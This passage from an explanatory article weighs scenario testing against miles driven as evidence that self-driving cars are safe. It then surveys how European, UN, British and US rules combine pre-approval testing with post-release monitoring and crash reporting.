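The best argument for counting miles is that real driving includes dangers no tester has imagined. A car could pass 14,000 scenarios and still fail in a situation for which nobody wrote one. Waymo's 95% reduction also measures serious injuries avoided, a claim that no number of passed scenarios can support.

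Supporters of scenario testing can reply that crash rates on real roads can be measured only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Autoware's faults would show up within a few hundred miles on a real road, but they would show up as crashes. Li and colleagues accept that driving on public roads is necessary but object that it covers rare, complex incidents poorly. A developer can also repeat a set of scenarios overnight after each update, whereas a change in the rate of serious crashes might take months to detect.

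One failure in a fair scenario is a good reason to hold software back, however many miles it has driven. Concluding that the software is as safe as a human driver requires crash rates from miles driven, even if it passes every scenario.

### How regulators combine them

European rules require both kinds of evidence, at different stages. Under UN Regulation 157, an approval authority checks the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car on a track and on the road. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles adds simulation, a list of traffic scenarios and a duty to report safety problems once the cars are in use.

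The EU regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, a manufacturer would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the target. No company can do that before approval, so the manufacturer has to argue from scenarios, simulation and whatever driving data it has until a record on the road is available after approval.

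A UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving in January 2026, with a final vote planned for June. The draft follows the same pattern. A manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, and authorities can check it with their own tests. Monitoring and reporting continue after the cars are on sale.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of an average driver. The system provides for approval before use and investigation of incidents afterwards. The government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

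The United States has relied more on evidence from after release. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which don't include a driving test for the software. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Such reports make a record like Waymo's possible, but a regulator that relies on them learns that a program is dangerous only after a vehicle running it has crashed.
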